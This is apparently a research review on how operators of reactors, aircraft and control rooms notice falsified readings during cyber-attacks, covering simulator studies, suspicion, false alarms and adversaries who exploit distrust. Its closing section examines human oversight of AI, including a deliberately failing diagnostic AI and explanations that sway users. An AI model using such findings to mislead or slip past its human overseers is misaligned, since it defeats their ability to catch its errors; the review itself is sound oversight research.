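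The crew relied heavily on procedures, explaining that operators generally leave diagnosis until the plant is stable. They spent the first day of the experiment trying to work out what was wrong, then went back to following procedures, as they would at a real plant. They noticed that some readings did not fit what they had just done with the controls, and joked that one scenario "could be a cyber-attack". The automatic safety systems also helped, and Adams and colleagues report in their slides on the study that these sometimes acted before the operators did.

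Following procedures works only if operators can choose the right one, and they rely on alarms and other readings to do so. The crew said these had been crucial in every scenario, so the falsification must have left enough true information for them to choose a suitable procedure. If false readings led them to an unsuitable one, following it carefully could do harm. Adams and colleagues named this as a subject for later studies.

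The study shows that a crew can keep a simulated reactor safe while some displays falsely indicate normal conditions, but four scenarios are too few to estimate how often crews would succeed. A crew that failed in half of such scenarios would still get through four in a row about one time in 16. The workload result is also weak because only two people gave ratings. Those two were doing work that at least three people share on a real shift.

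### Noticing a problem without suspecting an attack

*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study at the Halden laboratory of IFE, a Norwegian research institute. A simulated attack on a turbine's pressure control raised the reactor pressure while the pressure readings stayed frozen. The operator knew how a reactor normally behaves and realised something was wrong, but did not suspect a cyber-attack. Existing safety procedures were enough to bring the plant to a safe state. When the researchers said there might be an attack, the operator began to doubt some of the other information.

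The operator's knowledge of the plant provided a partly independent check on its readings. When pressure rises, other things in the plant change too, so an intruder who falsifies only the pressure reading leaves those changes visible. The check weakens as the intruder falsifies more readings.

This wider doubt was reasonable if there might be an intruder, but the operator in the Halden control room had little information about the state of its computers, and so had no good way to decide which readings to doubt. Security specialists might have known, but Nystad found that they and the control room staff had no common language and did not understand each other's work well.

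A later Halden experiment tested whether a warning changes how operators deal with ambiguous faults (Nystad, 2023, *The operator's role in cybersecurity*). Eight reactor operators, working alone, each handled four failures that could have been technical or deliberate. Before the last two, the researchers warned them of a possible cyber incident. The warning made no significant difference to how the operators rated their workload, their understanding of the situation or their confidence.

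The warning seems to have affected what the operators considered. Three of the eight voiced concern about cyber security, four times in total, and always after the warning. The numbers are too small to be sure of the effect, and the warning always came in the second half of the session, so the operators' additional practice could also explain the change.

### A false cue to turn

A false reading can also imitate an ordinary event at the wrong moment. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018), 22 pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator. They had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a radio beacon. For half of them, the needle that points to the beacon swung round 8 miles before it, although this normally happens when an aircraft passes overhead. A pilot who believed the needle would think they had missed the turn. The researchers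 chose a problem they considered fairly easy to handle, since the pilots could use other beacons or descend below the cloud and look at the ground.

Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, an air traffic controller said that the aircraft could be under a cyber-attack that might have compromised its systems, and that no further radio communication was allowed. The warning was a false alarm for pilots whose needle worked. The researchers counted an approach as failed if the pilot turned too early.

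| Condition | Average workload, out of 100 | Failed approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no warning | 48.9 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, correct warning | 41.7 | 3 of 10 |
| No attack, false warning | 37.0 | 3 of 11 |
| No attack, no warning | 24.1 | 0 of 11 |

Without a warning, pilots under attack reported about twice the workload of the others. Their trust in the aircraft's systems averaged 3.95 out of 7, compared with 5.49. Gontar and colleagues measured trust with Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, so the lower score does not show whether the pilots thought the aircraft was faulty or suspected that someone was deceiving them. According to the researchers, the pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when trying to solve the problem.

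The false cue also drew attention away from flying. In the 25 seconds after the needle swung, unwarned pilots under attack spent 35% of their measured viewing time on the basic flying instruments, compared with 60% for pilots with a working needle. A false warning alone reduced the figure from 60% to 39%. Checking for an attack therefore takes attention away from flying even when there is no attack.

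Although the researchers assigned pilots at random, those under attack were older and more experienced, averaging 38 years old and about 6,060 flight hours, compared with 28 years old and about 950 hours for the others. If the groups had been equally experienced, the difference in failures might have been larger, since experience usually helps, or smaller, since long-serving airline pilots normally fly with automation and may have had less recent practice in steering by needles.

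Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for 6 failures among 10 pilots and none among 11. If the false needle had no effect, a difference this extreme would occur about 4 times in 1,000 (Fisher's exact test, counting each pilot once). The paper's overall test pools the warned and unwarned approaches, so it counts each pilot twice and treats the pilot's two approaches as unrelated.

### Whether the warning helped

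The evidence on warnings is much weaker. Under attack, failures fell from 6 in 10 without a warning to 3 in 10 with one. If the warning did nothing, a difference at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. Without an attack, failures rose from none to 3 in 11 with a warning, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 21% of the time. These percentages are rough because the same pilots flew both approaches. Gontar and colleagues also found that the warning had no significant effect on failures within either group.

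If the percentages were exact, the warning would prevent 30 failures in every 100 approaches with an attack and cause about 27 in every 100 without one. It would have to be correct about 48% of the time to prevent more failures than it caused, which is hard to achieve when attacks are rare.

A better warning might have a lower threshold. The researchers deliberately made this one vague to create uncertainty, and the ban on radio communication kept the pilots from asking for details. Pilots said afterwards that they would have liked to know which parts of the aircraft were affected and what the consequences might be. A pilot who knew that only one beacon was suspect could have ignored its needle and used the others, without rechecking the rest of the cockpit.

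### Alarms that pilots switched off

Operators notice a false alarm immediately, but have more trouble deciding how long to obey it. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested this with 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320. In one flight, a terrain alarm told them to pull up when they were about to land safely. In another, the collision-avoidance system reported aircraft that did not exist and told them to climb or descend. A third flight had no alarm, but the glide path that guides an aircraft down to the runway was false.

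In each case, at least a third of the pilots stopped using the affected system entirely.

| False signal | First response | What pilots later did with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain alarm | 20 broke off the landing and 10 landed | 12 switched it off |
| Collision alerts | All but one followed the instructions while the system was on its full setting | 15 reduced it to traffic alerts only, 11 switched it off and 4 left it fully on |
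| Glide path | 26 broke off the landing and 4 landed | 11 switched to satellite or radar guidance, 8 kept only the landing system's left-right guidance, 6 landed by eye and 1 used a radio beacon |

One passage in the paper implies that 18 pilots switched off the terrain alarm. This is probably a mistake, since in the detailed breakdown 12 pilots switched it off and 18 landed without doing so.

Pilots learn to respond to a terrain alarm automatically, and most of those who broke off the first landing did so within 100 feet of the alarm. Breaking off was the safe choice, because a pilot who wrongly ignores the alarm may hit the ground. By the second attempt, most of them had concluded that the alarm was false. Many who switched it off said they were sure enough of their position to see no undue risk. The land around the airport was mostly flat, and several of the pilots who landed on the first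 attempt said good weather had allowed them to.

The collision alerts caused more trouble, because pilots have to obey the system's instructions and cannot easily rule out an aircraft they can't see. On average they followed 4.5 instructions before they reduced the system's setting. Six pilots made additional manoeuvres to avoid the imaginary traffic, and two returned to the departure airport. Pilots noticed that air traffic control could not see the other aircraft and that the alerts were far too frequent. Some said they normally get no more than one such instruction a year. But they could not tell from these clues what to do, and they had no checklist for false collision alerts.

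During the attack, the collision-alert system was a distraction, and following its instructions could have sent the aircraft into the path of real traffic, so switching it off was not disuse. But if real traffic appeared later, a pilot with the system off would get no alert. The attack can therefore leave pilots as unprotected as FirstEnergy's operators were when their alarms failed unnoticed, though the pilots knew their system was off.

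The pilots Smith and colleagues recruited knew the study was about cyber security, which probably made them quicker to suspect an attack. Each flew a simulated Airbus A330 without a co-pilot, using two gaming computers and general-purpose controls, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by this setup. For each attack, at least 27 pilots said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft. However, the experimenter who ran the flights also interviewed the pilots, so they may have given more favourable answers than they would have anonymously.

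### Calm readings and alarming ones

Sandia National Laboratories' *Cybersecurity Scenarios 1* (2026) warns that, during a cyber-attack on an advanced reactor, the plant's condition can get worse either because people respond or because they don't. People are more likely to respond unnecessarily when an alarm is false, and to miss a necessary response when readings falsely look normal.

With the false glide path, everything looked right at first, and many pilots said the problem was hard to identify quickly. The 26 who broke off the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet, with a little over a minute left before touchdown. They often recognised the error only when they could see the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. In poor visibility, they would have seen those lights later or not at all.

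Pilots' own ratings did not follow this pattern. Of the 30, 28 thought the false collision alerts had made the flight less safe, compared with 19 for the glide path and 14 for the terrain alarm. They also reported the least extra work with the glide path. These ratings make sense for the flights they had just completed in good weather, but they may understate the danger of an attack that is hard to notice. Operators do not feel overloaded by a problem they haven't noticed, and none of these pilots rated a flight in which they found out too late.

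The German Aerospace Center tested several stealthy attacks in a replica Airbus A320 cockpit, without telling the pilots that the trials concerned cyber security. Seven airline captains each received false load figures before take-off. Six of their crews accepted the figures and one rejected them, although pilots said that in real life they would have looked further into such a large change. Two crews also received a false change of route during the flight, and both rejected it. Pilots normally have to agree a new route with air traffic control, which gives them an independent check.

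On six of the flights, altered data in the navigation computer would have brought the aircraft down short of the runway. The cloud was low enough to hide the error until late in the approach. Five crews found the error by comparing their altitude with the approach chart, which did not depend on the altered data. The sixth crew did not compare them, and broke off the approach only at the minimum height allowed without a view of the runway, because they still could not see it.

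Two of the crews also had a flight computer freeze. They noticed at once and treated it as an ordinary computer failure, which they regularly practise in simulators, without recognising it as an attack. This obvious failure was easier to handle here because it had a familiar remedy and other navigation equipment still worked. False collision alerts were just as obvious to Smith's pilots, but there was no agreed remedy, and the pilots responded in many different ways.

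The danger from a quiet attack depends mainly on whether an independent check comes in time, as the runway lights and the approach chart did. The danger from a false alarm depends on how much disruption or harm the prescribed response causes, and on what protection operators lose once they stop responding to the alarm. These results do not show that either is always worse. The comparison is also uneven, because the quiet attacks mostly interfered with guidance or data, while the false alarms imitated imminent danger.

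### Why operators first blame a fault

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft. In three flights the navigation display gave false directions, the speed display read too high, or the speed appeared to fall to zero. No alarm warned of the interference, and there was no air traffic controller to point it out. At first, all 30 seemed to assume that a radio or navigation instrument had failed.

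More experienced students responded sooner. The seven beginners took 52 seconds on average, the 14 with a private licence took 47, and the nine with a commercial licence or instructor rating took 42. The ten-second difference is plausible, but its statistical support is doubtful. Durieux and colleagues call the difference highly significant, but they give the test's threshold as 7.71, when it would be about 3.35 for three groups totalling 30 people.

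Students who responded quickly did not necessarily understand the cause. Students at every level tended to look for information that supported their first guess, although only one analyst judged this, using unvalidated categories. Experienced students were more likely to radio someone when they were unsure, which is useful whatever the cause. In a real flight, a controller with a separate source of position data might have noticed the aircraft going off course.

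The students also had some reason for their first guess. Airspeed indicators normally use air pressure, not satellite signals, so a sudden reading of zero suggests a faulty instrument more than a false GPS signal. The researchers counted a flight as a failure if the pilot wrongly concluded that the airspeed indicator had failed, started the wrong procedure and ignored correct readings elsewhere. The last two errors are more serious than the wrong diagnosis, because a pilot who blames the instrument but then flies by a good backup will be safe.

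Nystad reports interviews with 20 operators and managers at American and Swedish nuclear plants. They too said they would first assume that an abnormal reading came from a technical failure, though they would investigate any such reading. Several faults in unrelated systems would make them suspect something else. In a separate table-top exercise, five air traffic controllers did not suspect an attack until the final scenario, which included an on-screen message from the intruders.

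It makes sense for operators to suspect an ordinary fault first, because most strange readings come from one. Doing so can also lead them to the right action during an attack. Smith and colleagues argue that crews should ultimately handle a fault and an attack in much the same way. This holds if the procedure leads operators to working equipment that an intruder has not also reached, but an operator who never considers an attack has no reason to ask where a backup's data come from.

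### What such small samples can establish

None of these experiments, including those published since 2023, had more than 30 participants. Samples this small are enough to show that experienced operators can keep a reactor cooled despite readings that falsely appear normal, and that a trained pilot can act on one false movement of a needle. They are much less useful for estimating how often either happens.

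In Smith's study, 12 of 30 pilots (40%) switched off the terrain alarm. If the 30 were a random sample of airline pilots, the true share could plausibly be about 25% to 58%. For the 6 failures in 10 unwarned approaches under attack, the range is about 31% to 83%. Neither range accounts for the artificial setting or the use of volunteers.

A small study can also miss a real effect. If a warning reduced failures from 60% to 30%, researchers would need about 42 pilots in each of two separate groups for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Gontar's experiment had about a quarter of that number, so it leaves open whether warnings help. The Halden study, which found that a warning made no significant difference to eight operators, leaves this open too.

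In studies of reactors, airliners, light aircraft and air traffic control, participants noticed that something was wrong but did not first think of an attack. The studies used different tasks and measures, so a flaw in one is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the pattern is limited to people who had no warning, and the evidence comes mostly from what participants said or what observers inferred.

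Larger experiments are hard to arrange because licensed operators and full simulators are scarce. Simpler simulators could widen the pool of participants. *Cyberattack Scenarios for the Rancor Microworld Simulator* (Makrakis, 2022) describes plans for a study using a simplified simulated nuclear plant that non-experts can learn to run, partly to find out whether operators can distinguish regular faults from cyber incidents. A larger sample of non-experts would give more precise results, but those results might not apply to people with decades of experience of how a plant behaves.

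*Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations for systemic resilience assessment in cyber-socio-technical systems* (Simone, Bortolini and colleagues, 2025) uses a small physical plant in Ancona, Italy, with water and air in place of oil and gas. In one scenario, the level reading is falsely low while the tank is filling. Operators can walk over and inspect the equipment, which few simulators allow, and motion sensors help record how long they take to detect the problem. Simone and colleagues then run 500 computer simulations that sample randomly from the recorded behaviour. The simulations can show how differences between those operators affect the plant, but they add no information about people who did not take part.

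In the cockpit and reactor studies, the false readings broadly followed a plan that the researchers had set in advance. An intruder could watch the operator and change the readings in response, for example when the operator turned to a second display. The experiments therefore tested how people cope with deliberately falsified readings, but not how they cope with an opponent who adapts to them. A larger sample would not fix this limitation.

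## Suspicion and its costs to the operator

Participants in the cockpit and control room experiments usually noticed that something was wrong but did not at first suspect an attack. Making operators more suspicious could help, but suspicion takes time and attention, and on nearly every shift there is no intruder to find.

### What suspicion is

*The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines suspicion as being uncertain, thinking hard about possible explanations, and perceiving that someone may have harmful intentions, all at the same time. The definition draws on research from fields including psychology, management and neurology.

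Suppose a tank is filling but its level reading is not rising. A suspicious operator thinks an intruder may have frozen the reading, but has not made up their mind and is still considering other causes. An operator who wonders only whether the gauge is stuck is also uncertain and looking for explanations, but does not suspect anyone. An operator who is convinced that an intruder froze the reading perceives ill intent but is no longer uncertain.

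Low trust differs from suspicion in that it can be a settled judgement and need not involve an enemy. An operator who knows that a display always reads 10% high has little trust in its figures but nothing to investigate. Bobko and his co-authors argue that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it. General scepticism is the habit of asking for evidence whatever the source, and an operator can practise it on every shift without thinking of an attacker.

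Suspicion also differs from paranoia, in which a person has already decided, irrationally, that someone means harm. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Air Force, includes a questionnaire that distinguishes trust, suspicion and paranoia. In one item, a computer is running slower than normal. A trusting person keeps working. A suspicious person tries to think of reasons for the delay, or worries that someone is trying to hack the machine. A paranoid person is certain that something is very wrong and shuts the computer down at once.

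That questionnaire measures how prone people are to suspicion. Another measures how suspicious they are at a given moment by averaging their answers to 20 statements about uncertainty, mental effort, ill intent and suspicion in general. The average does not fully match the definition of suspicion, which requires uncertainty, mental effort and perceived ill intent together. An operator who is very puzzled but suspects nobody can still get a middling score.

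### Grazioli's model of detecting deception

Stefano Grazioli's model of how people detect deception, which Gontar and colleagues apply to pilots, has four steps. In the example of the tank, they would work like this:

1. **Activation.** The operator compares the readings with what they expect. The level should be rising but isn't, and this discrepancy draws their attention.
2. **Hypothesis generation.** The operator thinks of possible explanations, such as a stuck gauge, a closed valve, a leak or a falsified reading.
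3. **Hypothesis evaluation.** The operator tests each explanation against what they know about the plant. If the valve were closed, for instance, the flow meter should read zero.
4. **Global assessment.** The operator combines the explanations that survived into a judgement about whether the reading is deceptive.

A false-normal reading can make the operator fail at the first step, because it matches what the operator expects. The student pilots who assumed an instrument failure completed that step but had trouble with the next.

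An operator who never considers deception cannot confirm it, however strong the evidence. Suppose readings freeze in three unrelated systems at once, which is 500 times as likely with an intruder as without one. An operator who had put the chance of an intruder at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 in 21, but one who had put it at zero would stay there, because 500 times zero is zero. In practice, a colleague or an obvious clue can still make the operator consider an intruder, but by then it may be too late to prevent damage.

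People who consider the possibility of deception can still fail to detect it. In *Where did they go wrong?*, Grazioli (2004) sent 80 business students to either a real shopping website or a copy with six deceptive changes, such as forged praise from authoritative sources. Prompting students to consider deception helped them only slightly. Those who detected it differed from those who missed it mainly in how well they could evaluate the possibility. In *Looking Without Seeing*, Grazioli and Wang similarly found that internet shoppers perceived the clues to a deceptive site but could not weigh and combine them. Both studies suggest that people often fail at evaluating possible deception and combining the clues, and that a bare warning does little to help.

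Professionals can fail there too. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review the accounts of four real companies, without telling them that all four had committed fraud. Many missed the manipulation, but a few caught it consistently. The researchers argue that the successful auditors interpreted each inconsistency in light of what the company's managers wanted and could do. A computer model that reasoned this way detected the frauds. When the researchers gave it each auditor's mistakes about accounting, it reproduced 84 of the 96 results. Those mistakes came from the same 96 reviews, so the match is weaker evidence than a test on new cases would be.

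An operator could reason the same way, asking who would want the level reading to stay constant and what else that person would need to falsify. But all four companies in the study were fraudulent, so the study does not show how often the successful auditors would have accused an honest company. An operator who suspects deception behind every inconsistency would catch attacks but would also shut down plants that were running normally.

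### Whether suspicious operators do better

The most direct test involved 32 US Air Force officers supervising an unmanned ground vehicle. Each officer dealt with eight scenarios, ranging from a training mission in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East (Beling, 2016). An automated monitor called Sentinel warned the officers of cyber-attacks, but it sometimes missed an attack or gave a false alert.

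*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) found that greater suspicion was associated with worse performance, measured by the quality and speed of decisions. Beling's early results also linked suspicion to more false alarms and more missed attacks.

False alerts did not make the officers more suspicious, and the researchers rated 95.3% of the responses to them highly desirable. When Sentinel missed an attack, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their responses were also much worse, with 17.2% classed as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliance on the system.

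These results do not show that suspicion caused the poor decisions. An attack with no alert gives operators a reason to be suspicious and also a harder problem, so difficulty could explain both the suspicion and the mistakes. To separate the effects of suspicion and difficulty, researchers would have to vary suspicion while keeping the scenario the same. Suspicion's effect on speed is also unclear. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay's dissertation on the experiment, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, this means more suspicious officers responded faster, but the 2019 paper implies the opposite. Different ways of scoring response time might explain the conflict.

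Calhoun and his co-authors describe another experiment, which studied what makes people suspicious. In it, 261 students chose routes for a simulated military convoy with advice from an automated aid. The experimenters warned all of them that enemy agents might have hacked the aid. The aid recommended the best route every time to some students, the worst every time to others, and a mixture to a third group. After each choice, the students learned how good their route was.

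Suspicion was highest among students who always received bad advice and lowest among those who always received good advice. The researchers had expected mixed advice to arouse the most suspicion, because it was the least predictable. The quality of the advice accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion and 11% of the variation in perceived ill intent. An intruder who lets an aid give good advice until a chosen moment would therefore arouse little suspicion, even in people who know that someone may have hacked it.

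A heavier workload also made students less suspicious overall and reduced the effort they put into finding explanations, but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in each. Some students had unlimited time, while the busiest had to calculate fuel needs by hand and choose a route within 15 seconds. If the effect holds in control rooms, operators will be slightly less suspicious during busy periods, when an intruder might prefer to act.

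### About 555 false alarms for each true one

If only one of the 10,000 shifts in the earlier example were compromised, instead of 10, a vigilant operator would still have a 90% chance of suspecting it and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, the operator would catch 0.9 compromised shifts and raise about 500 false alarms, or about 555 false alarms for each correct suspicion. A given suspicion would therefore have less than a 0.2% chance of being correct.

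An operator who works 220 shifts a year would raise 11 false alarms a year, or 440 in a 40-year career. If compromised shifts occur independently, the operator has about a 45% chance of retiring without a single correct suspicion. Such an operator would learn from experience that suspicion is a waste of time, even though each suspicion might have been reasonable.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the operator responds. If each one leads to a ten-minute check, the plant spends about 93 hours on these checks for every attack it catches. If each one leads to a shutdown, the plant shuts down needlessly 555 times for every attack it catches. A sensible operator would therefore start with a quick check and take stronger action only if the check supports the suspicion.

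The next table assumes two independent checks, each of which confirms 95% of correct suspicions and 1% of false ones.

| What the operator requires before acting | Attacks caught per 10,000 shifts | False alarms acted on per 10,000 shifts | False alarms for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion alone | 0.90 | 500 | 555 |
| One check that confirms it | 0.86 | 5 | 6 |
| Two checks that confirm it | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

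The operator would need the second check only about six times in 10,000 shifts, so it could be slow and expensive. But a few more attacks would get through, and many more would if both checks used data that the intruder had falsified.

These figures depend on how often shifts are compromised, which nobody knows for most plants. If intelligence services warned that an intruder was targeting a plant, and 1 shift in 100 there was compromised, the same operator would raise only about 5.5 false alarms for each true one. A level of suspicion that was wasteful can therefore become sensible when the threat rises.

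People often give too little weight to how rare something is, an error called base rate neglect, and experts can make it too. Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) studied expert red teamers, who attack computer systems to test their defences. On a practice network, one server seemed to have a vulnerability that was extremely unlikely in that setting. The experts gave too much weight to how the server looked and too little to how rare such a vulnerability would be there. They were playing attackers, so the result does not show how plant operators would judge a strange reading.

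### Workload and stress

A false warning alone raised workload by about 13 points out of 100 among Gontar's pilots. Gontar and his colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Leanne Hirshfield and co-workers that found a higher workload in computer users under cyber-attack. Neither result isolates the effect of suspicion, because the pilots had an unusual warning to interpret, and people under attack have a real problem to solve as well as a possible enemy to think about. Still, suspicion by definition involves mental effort, so a suspicious operator is bound to have less attention for other work.

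This effort may also be hard to sustain. Calhoun and his co-authors report preliminary findings from an experiment with 370 people, in which suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. If operators respond the same way, an instruction to stay suspicious would gradually lose its effect, and an intruder could wait for that to happen.

There is still little direct evidence of how cyber-attacks affect control room operators' stress. Adeboboye, Amazu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological Assessment of Acute Stress in Control Room Operators During Cyberattack Conditions*, expect sudden attacks to raise stress and impair decisions. They plan to test this at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, where students and staff will run a simulated formaldehyde plant while an attacker alters its process values twice in each scenario. They will measure heart rate, blood pressure and breathing,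 but have published no results. They base their expectation partly on an earlier study in which pulse rates rose in complex situations with several alarms. That study included no attacks, so it shows only that demanding control room work raises the pulse.

Every scenario in the new study will include attacks, and each scenario will be harder than the last, so a higher pulse in the final one could be due to the added difficulty rather than the attacks. Comparing measurements taken just before and after each attack should show the effect of the attacks more clearly.

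### Doubt that spreads

Suspicion of one system can make an operator doubt others, as happened to the Halden operator who heard there might be an attack. The evidence on how far doubt spreads is mixed. Gontar and his colleagues cite one study in which distrust spread to other functions and other studies that found the opposite. No experiment has measured how much harm operators do by doubting healthy systems during a cyber-attack.

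The evidence that suspicion spreads between people is more direct. In an experiment that Calhoun and his co-authors describe, 31 people watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which students had cheated. Viewers became more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly if the group included an actor who expressed suspicion. The effects were large, but the sample was small and the viewers were judging people, not machines.

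Doubt that spreads between operators in a control room could help or do harm. One operator's doubt might prompt colleagues to make a check that none of them would have made alone. But if five operators are doubtful only because the same colleague is, their doubts are not five independent pieces of evidence, even if their agreement feels convincing.

### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

People who experience repeated false alarms become slower or less willing to respond to true ones. Researchers have measured this "cry-wolf effect" in several settings. Gontar and colleagues cite research in which a high workload made it worse, so an operator busy checking false alarms may be more likely to ignore the next alarm.

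Ignoring alarms can end in disuse. The pilots who switched off alarms during a simulated attack did so within a single flight.

It is less clear how quickly people stop listening to warnings about cyber-attacks. In Gontar's experiment, one false warning did not significantly change pilots' trust in the aircraft. The warning was deliberately vague, which may have made it seem less wrong when nothing happened. The researchers expect repeated false warnings to reduce trust considerably, but they did not test a second one.

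It is also unclear whether operators start to ignore their own suspicions. The vigilant operator in the base-rate example would have reason to, after hundreds of false suspicions. An engineer can adjust an alarm's threshold, but nobody can set the threshold for an operator's suspicion, and few plants would have a record of how often an operator's suspicions were wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

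When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", because blaming them protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Operators of a compromised system are particularly at risk of this, because the system can hide the evidence they need. After an accident, investigators can see which reading was false and ask why the operator believed it, but at the time the operator had only that reading and thousands of earlier ones that had been true.

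The evidence for this cost comes from argument and individual cases, because none of the suspicion experiments measured blame. Some investigators blamed the operators at Three Mile Island despite the misleading valve light. An anonymous official on the attackers' side said the Iranians fired people at Natanz.

Managers can also blame operators for being too cautious. A manager who counts mistakes would find that the vigilant operator in the example was wrong more than 99.8% of the time. If the plant punishes false alarms, that operator has a reason to keep suspicions private, whereas a plant that punishes only missed attacks gives the operator a reason to report everything and stop the plant often.

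### How an adversary can gain from distrust

An intruder who fakes a normal reading needs the operator to trust it, but an intruder can also gain by making operators doubt something that works.

An intruder can disable an alarm without touching the part that detects faults, by adding false alarms until operators stop responding. Suppose that half of a plant's alarms are real and that an operator acts whenever the chance of a real fault is at least 10%. If the intruder adds four false alarms for every alarm the plant already produces, the share of real alarms falls to 10%. With any more, the operator stops responding, even though the rule is sensible.

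An intruder can also discredit an independent gauge. In the earlier example where an aid and a gauge disagree, suppose a few staged errors convince the operator that the gauge is right 90% of the time instead of 98%. The operator will then tolerate a 9% chance of a deliberate wrong answer from the aid instead of 1%, and will follow the compromised aid even when the gauge correctly shows that it is wrong.

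Some adversaries want operators to react to a suspected attack. One that wants to stop production gains from every needless shutdown, and may only have to convince the staff that an attack is under way. AFCEA, a US association for military communications, reports that one pilot in tests of the security monitor Sentinel worried that an attacker might target the monitor itself and prompt pilots to make harmful decisions. Following a fixed procedure whenever the monitor sounds would also make pilots' responses predictable, and Gontar and his colleagues warn that attackers could exploit knowledge of those responses.

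These methods are easy to notice, as the false collision alerts were. A burst of false alarms may lead to an investigation that finds the intruder, whereas a well-made false-normal reading attracts no attention. Causing distrust therefore suits an adversary who wants quick disruption better than one who wants to stay hidden for months.

The exception is when operators distrust the wrong thing. As the staff at Natanz came to doubt their machines and one another, they had less reason to doubt the readings.

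## What is different when the suspect system is an AI

A tank gauge only displays a number, which is the same for everyone, and an operator who doubts it can inspect the tank. An AI built on a language model can explain its answers, tailor them to the person asking, give the operator a summary in place of the evidence, and take more actions in an hour than anyone could review. Researchers have mostly studied these differences with AI that made ordinary mistakes or that experimenters had set to fail, so the results apply to a compromised AI only by inference.

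### Physicians and a failing heart-sound AI

A medical trial shows how people cope when a gauge-like AI malfunctions. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians: 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a picture of each sound wave and unlimited replays. An AI gave a one-word recommendation for each recording, and the researchers told participants that it had been right 96% of the time in validation.

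In fact the researchers had set the recommendations by hand. They were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired the sound with a picture from a different recording, as another clue that something was badly wrong.

| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendations that were right | 90% | 0% |
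| Participants' answers that were right, with the AI's help | 81% | 58% |
| Participants' confidence in their answers, out of 5 | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Participants' trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Each recording had only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong on the last ten could have scored 100% on them by choosing the opposite. Participants gave the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline, and the other 30 had not noticed one.

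The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, then let them change their minds. The researchers expected judging first to help, but on the last ten recordings these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. If the order made no difference, a gap this large on those recordings would still occur about 9% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't show that judging first is harmful, but it doesn't show the expected benefit either.

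This group lost accuracy because participants often gave up a correct first answer after seeing the AI's. Their first answers did not get significantly worse, even in the last block, where participants saw the same mismatched pictures, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

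Deferring to the AI was reasonable at the start. Suppose a participant judges about 80% of heart sounds correctly unaided and the AI is right 96% of the time. In any single disagreement, the AI is more likely to be right. But the number of disagreements can show that the AI has failed. If the AI and the participant make unrelated errors, they should disagree on about two recordings in ten, compared with about eight if the AI is always wrong. An AI that was still 96% accurate would produce eight or more disagreements in a block of ten less than once in 5,000 blocks. The published procedure includes no step at which participants learned the correct answers, so counting disagreements was one of the few ways to detect the failure, but people concentrating on one recording at a time are unlikely to keep count.

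Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants also worked without a patient or any other clinical information. The AI's decline was steep and always came in the same order, so the trial provides little evidence about faults that come and go. Still, participants had the original recording and as much time as they wanted, and the AI did not try to justify its answers. Operators supervising a newer kind of AI may have none of these advantages.

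### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can help an operator find a mistake. If an AI says a pump is causing low pressure and cites a flow reading, the operator can look up the reading. An explanation that nobody checks is much weaker evidence. Suppose an operator thinks an answer is 90% likely to be right, and the AI gives convincing explanations for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise the operator's estimate only to about 90.5%. A compromised AI might explain its false answers just as well as its true ones, in which case the explanation should not change the estimate.

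*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much explanations change people's views. Its 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, checked the verdicts of software that detects cyber-attacks on drones. One group saw only the verdict. Another had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. A third could question a chatbot that put the same analyses into words. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, six of which the software got wrong. The researchers mixed up the software's stated confidence so that a confident verdict was no more likely to be right. Participants answered once before using the interface and again afterwards.

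| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Adopted the software's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

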